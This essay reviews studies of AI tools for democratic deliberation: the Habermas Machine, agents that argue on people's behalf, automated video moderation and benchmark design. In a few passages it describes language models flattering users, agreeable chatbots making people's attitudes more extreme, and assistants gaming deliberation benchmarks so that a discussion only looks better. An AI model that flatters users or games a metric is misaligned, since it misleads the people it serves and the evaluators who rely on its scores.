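One question takes about 15 minutes. The unusual part is the simulated election in steps 3 and 4. Suppose the only drafts are "hints only", "hints first, then the answer" and "answers on request".

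| Predicted ranking, favourite first | People |
|---|---|
| Hints only, hints first, answers | 2 |
| Answers, hints first, hints only | 2 |
| Hints first, answers, hints only | 1 |

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs and, if one draft beats all the others, picks it. "Hints first" beats each rival by three to two, although only one person ranks it first.

The result depends on the predictions. If the reward model wrongly predicts that the fifth person likes "answers" best, "answers" wins both its contests three to two. The participants can correct this mistake only if the drafts they see include "hints first". Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that such predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English, so the same people could lose out repeatedly. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

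### The 2024 experiments

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine in Britain with 5,734 participants (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Groups of up to five people discussed social and political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For comparison, other people acted as mediators and wrote group statements.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to the human mediators' and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Revised statements won more approval than the originals. The groups were less divided afterwards, but Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found no such effect when people only shared their opinions. The results replicated in a sample that matched the British population.

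When the machine worked from the opinions alone, majority and minority views influenced its statements roughly in proportion to how many people held them. After the critiques, minority views had more than proportional influence. This departs from strict equality, as did the formula Anthropic used in 2023, but it may be better than the usual alternative, since other researchers have found that language models' summaries tend to underrepresent minorities.

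The experiments are good evidence that the machine can write statements people like, but they don't show that it beats a professional mediator. They also tell us little about what current models could do, because the machine's reward model was already dated in 2024. Convergence is harder to interpret than approval, because a group can converge when its members understand each other or when a fluent statement persuades them all of the same mistake. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues checked whether bias in the statements predicted how people's opinions changed and found no relationship. This makes manipulation less likely but doesn't show that anybody's reasoning improved.

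### What the design set aside

In their 2026 assessment, Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of the opinions and prioritized combining them fairly. If all five parents and teachers believe a false claim about how pupils learn, the machine will turn that claim into a balanced and popular statement. The ideal deliberation requires information as well as fairness, and a citizens' assembly would at least have heard from experts.

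They suggest adding an AI assistant that answers factual questions from balanced material, or one that helps each person express a view before the group meets. Either might reduce the advantage of educated participants. But a one-to-one coach that builds rapport could also manipulate people, and somebody would still have to choose the balanced material. The machine also depends on people describing their opinions sincerely, and participants who use it repeatedly may learn to exaggerate to their advantage.

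Nobody has yet shown that the method works for large groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But if six votes out of ten decided the outcome at every level, a minority of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 residents could determine the final statement if they happened to sit in the right places. Random seating would make this very unlikely, but the risk is greater if organisers let friends or neighbours sit together.

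### Common ground without conversation

Participants communicate only with the mediator and never with each other, an arrangement known as caucus mediation. Nobody can talk over anyone else, and people can give their opinions anonymously. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they usually felt they had affected the outcome. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that the format gives people little chance to develop trust or empathy.

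Judged by its features, the machine does well on equal voice and freedom from pressure but poorly on reason-giving. A teacher who writes that finished answers stop pupils from learning can't tell whether the parents have considered her point. She sees only a statement that may reflect it, and her critique goes to the software. It is debatable whether this meets the minimum requirement for an exchange of reasons, as it is for voting platforms, although a critique can at least change the next draft.

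To someone who cares only about results, the lack of conversation between participants matters if talking would have led to a different statement. Researchers could test this by giving many groups the same question and briefing, having half use the AI mediator and half talk to each other, and then comparing the resulting rules.

Closeness in value depends on what the group needs. A school that wants a workable rule by Friday may lose little by skipping the conversation, but parents and teachers who distrust each other may lose most of the benefit. By second-best reasoning, skipping the conversation can also be an advantage. If everyone in the group defers to the head teacher, for example, private writing may bring out objections that people would hold back in a meeting.

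People may be able to get some of the benefits of conversation without talking to each other. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people on workplace policies, such as a higher minimum wage. Some participants explored a map of people whom an AI had interviewed for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. The map arranged the interviewees by their predicted support for each policy, and participants listened to recordings of those with different views. All participants then faced decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had used the map saw the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust and understanding, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with the others.

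Hearing a stranger explain how low pay affected her family is probably a good reason to respect a decision one dislikes. But the map could also make a bad decision easier to accept. A company that had ignored its users could show them moving interviews and get them to accept a rule without changing it.

### Agents that speak for people

The Habermas Machine still requires people to write and respond. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that take part in a discussion on a person's behalf. An agent interviews the person about the topic, then argues for that person's views in a text discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, under an alias. After each round, a separate Policy Writer agent redrafts the group's policy.

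Anthis and colleagues began with simulated people. A language model wrote their life stories to match the US population on characteristics such as age, gender and occupation. In 1,000 discussions, agents representing these people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. Some of their ideas were interesting, such as protecting agents that report other agents, modelled on the law for human whistleblowers. But the simulated people were so easy to satisfy that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Real citizens would probably have disagreed more, so a simulated person's approval is weak evidence that a rule is acceptable.

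To create disagreement, Anthis and colleagues had the agents divide a budget between four priorities. For AI and privacy, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. They measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |p − g|

Here p is the percentage the person wanted for a priority, g is the percentage the group gave it, and Σ adds up the differences. If someone wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

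Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific percentages. They also had more influence if they spoke later in a round. Agents that used Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those that used Mistral Large had the least. Relying on personal stories rather than structured logic made no significant difference, which should ease the worry of critics such as Sanders and Young that deliberation rewards an educated style of argument. But the other results suggest a new form of inequality, in which people who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, get more of what they want.

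### How people judged their agents

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three processes in random order. In direct discussion, the participant talked with four AI agents that played other people. In the agent process, an agent interviewed the participant and took her place. In the baseline process, a single AI model interviewed her and wrote the budget alone, using her interview and four invented ones.

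Participants rated direct discussion 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches only one of their three measures of satisfaction, and the same calculation on their reported effects gives lower figures for the other two.

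| Measure | Agents' advantage over single model | Direct discussion's advantage over single model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The advantages are in standard deviations. People preferred the agents to the single model on every measure, but how closely the agents matched direct discussion is much less certain.

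Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and said nothing they wouldn't have said themselves. This is useful evidence, but it relies on participants' own impressions. A stricter check would compare an agent's arguments and concessions with those the same person made in a live discussion of the same topic. People may also change their minds when someone responds to them, and an agent working from an earlier interview can only predict how. Participants' own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after the agent process, so people still reconsidered when agents represented them, though slightly less.

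The study's most serious limit is that no participant talked with another person, so it can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. In "direct discussion", each participant talked with four AI agents. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly over whether they would prefer it to one with the agents.

People who received less cooperative agents liked the agent process more, and such agents had also gained more influence in the simulations. If everyone chose an aggressive agent for this reason, the outcome of the discussion could depend on which agents were most stubborn. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but haven't tested this.

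### Whether a simulated participant counts

The ideal deliberation allows proxies, so an AI agent could have some value for inclusion. A good human proxy represents a particular person, takes instructions from her and answers to her afterwards. An agent that interviewed a night-shift nurse, showed her what it had argued and let her correct it would meet all of these conditions to some degree. She would count as included by proxy, much as if she had sent a colleague to the meeting.

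A simulated person built from census figures satisfies none of them. Nobody gave it instructions or can complain that it got her views wrong. It might still raise an argument that the real participants had missed, which would improve the information available to them. But an organiser who seats one citizen with four simulated people should report only one participant.

The number of agents can overstate the diversity of views in a discussion, even when every agent represents a real person. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the default leanings of their underlying model during a debate. If 10,000 agents use the same model and drift in the same direction, the discussion may contain far fewer than 10,000 independent perspectives. An evaluator should therefore count who was represented at the start and check whether minority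 positions are still present in the last round.

Anthis and colleagues also see agents as a way to consult the public on private information that a company or government can't share. This would let people influence decisions that insiders now make alone. But a user who isn't allowed to see the evidence can't judge whether her agent gave in for a good reason. By Lafont's standard, she would be deferring blindly unless she had another reason to expect the agent to decide as she would.

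### Automated moderation

Other tools automate the chair's job and leave the discussion to people. The best-documented is Stanford's video platform, which hosted Meta's polls. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), written by the platform's developers, reports that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, usually in rooms of 8 to 15.

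The software encourages quiet individuals to speak and prompts the whole room after 20 seconds of silence. Some prompts mention the argument in the briefing that the group has discussed least. A group moves to the next topic if more than half of those who respond to a poll agree, or automatically once it has used 120% of its allotted time. Software also flags speech that seems abusive, but a human supervisor decides what to do about it.

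Two parts of the ideal, equality and transparency, can conflict. The developers tested a weighted queue that distributed speaking time slightly more equally, but they chose a simple queue because everyone could see how it worked. It seems reasonable to give up a little equality for a rule that participants can check.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Finland, which compared in-person meetings with a human moderator, video meetings with a human moderator, and meetings on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. A trial in Nepal, where the technology was less reliable, had mostly similar results. This suggests that deliberation can have its usual effect on opinions without human moderators, but it doesn't establish that the discussions were equally good. The platform's developers say they have not managed to reproduce the friendships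 and understanding that form over coffee and meals.

Cheap moderation also doesn't give anyone more time to speak. Participants in Meta's 2023 poll had 3.8 hours of scheduled room time for 38 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. With about ten people in a room on average, each person had roughly 36 seconds per proposal, before subtracting time for introductions. The software lets an organiser run more rooms at once, which eases the conflict between participation and equality, but the organiser would still have to cut the number of proposals or pay people to stay longer to make the deliberation deeper.

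### Benchmarks and how to game them

Developers often judge such tools by how satisfied users are. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) objects that language models tend to flatter people. It cites experiments in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones biased, although both were equally slanted.

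Enríquez and colleagues call for benchmarks of deliberative quality instead. As starting points they suggest the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) and measures of changes in knowledge and opinion, along with measures of perspective-taking and consensus formation. Consensus is a questionable target, since Habermas expects public debate to produce well-informed disagreement, and a tool can produce consensus by avoiding the hard question. Enríquez and colleagues partly recognise this danger, as they prefer tools that discover agreement among people's written statements over tools that, like the Habermas Machine, generate the agreement.

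A benchmark can also stop working once developers train their tools to do well on it. Suppose a parent types "just give them hints", and a writing assistant expands this into two complete justifications and a compliment to the other side. Her DQI code for justification would rise from 0 to 3, although her thinking had not changed. An assistant could also raise the DRI by telling people which ranking of the options would match their stated concerns. The score would rise whether they reflected on the advice or simply accepted it. If a language model did the coding, a tool could also learn to produce text that this particular model scores highly.

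The Habermas Machine has a version of this problem because its developers trained it to maximise the group's approval, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. If all five members of the homework group would endorse "chatbots should help pupils learn", but only four would endorse "hints first, then the answer", a system that maximised only approval would choose the first statement, which leaves the school without a rule. The machine's statements were informative in small groups, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the same approach could produce short, bland ones in large groups.

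As a safeguard, evaluators can keep at least one measure out of the training. For example, they could take the assistant away after the discussion and ask each participant for the strongest reason on the other side, then ask people who hold that view whether the answer is fair. If the DQI had risen but these answers were no better, the tool would only have improved how the discussion looked. Conversely, Enríquez and colleagues describe a chatbot that made extreme views more moderate by asking people to spell out the arguments for their position. It worked by helping them see other perspectives, not by improving their arguments, so a benchmark for argument quality would have missed the benefit.

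### Losing the ability to deliberate

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that by making discussion smoother, software can remove the effort that develops the skills democracy needs, even if it produces excellent recommendations. If a program rewrites every harsh remark politely, for instance, people never learn to stay in the room with someone who is angry. They work with DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, and think assemblies matter partly because members practise these skills. They list seven such "muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. *Computation and Deliberation*, a response to the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM, likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

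Chwalisz and colleagues borrow a test from the scientist David Krakauer, who asks what happens to an ability when a tool is taken away. People who have trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus complements their ability. A tool competes with an ability if the ability fades once the tool is gone. By this test, translation and transcription do almost no harm to participants' abilities. Drafting a first summary for the group to correct takes away a little practice, but the time saved may justify this. An agent that does all the arguing takes away participants' practice at arguing altogether.

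They give an example of a better use from assemblies in Japan. After an expert has spoken, members use an app that asks them what they think and what they still don't understand. They look at everyone's answers together before they start talking. The app gives quieter members a way to contribute, and the members still do the thinking themselves.

Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is not yet established. Few of these tools have been through Krakauer's test, so Chwalisz and colleagues mostly infer a tool's likely effect from how it works. An experiment could apply the test directly by having half of a large set of groups hold several discussions with an AI mediator and the other half hold them without one. All the groups would then discuss a new question without help. If the groups that had used the mediator did worse, the result would support the objection.

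Its force also depends on what the tool replaces. People lose a chance to practise deliberating when a developer replaces its citizens' assembly with agents, but not when the developer's employees previously wrote every rule alone. In the second case, users may gain some influence if the developer consults agents that represent them. The danger is that the agents prove so cheap and convenient that the company never holds an assembly.
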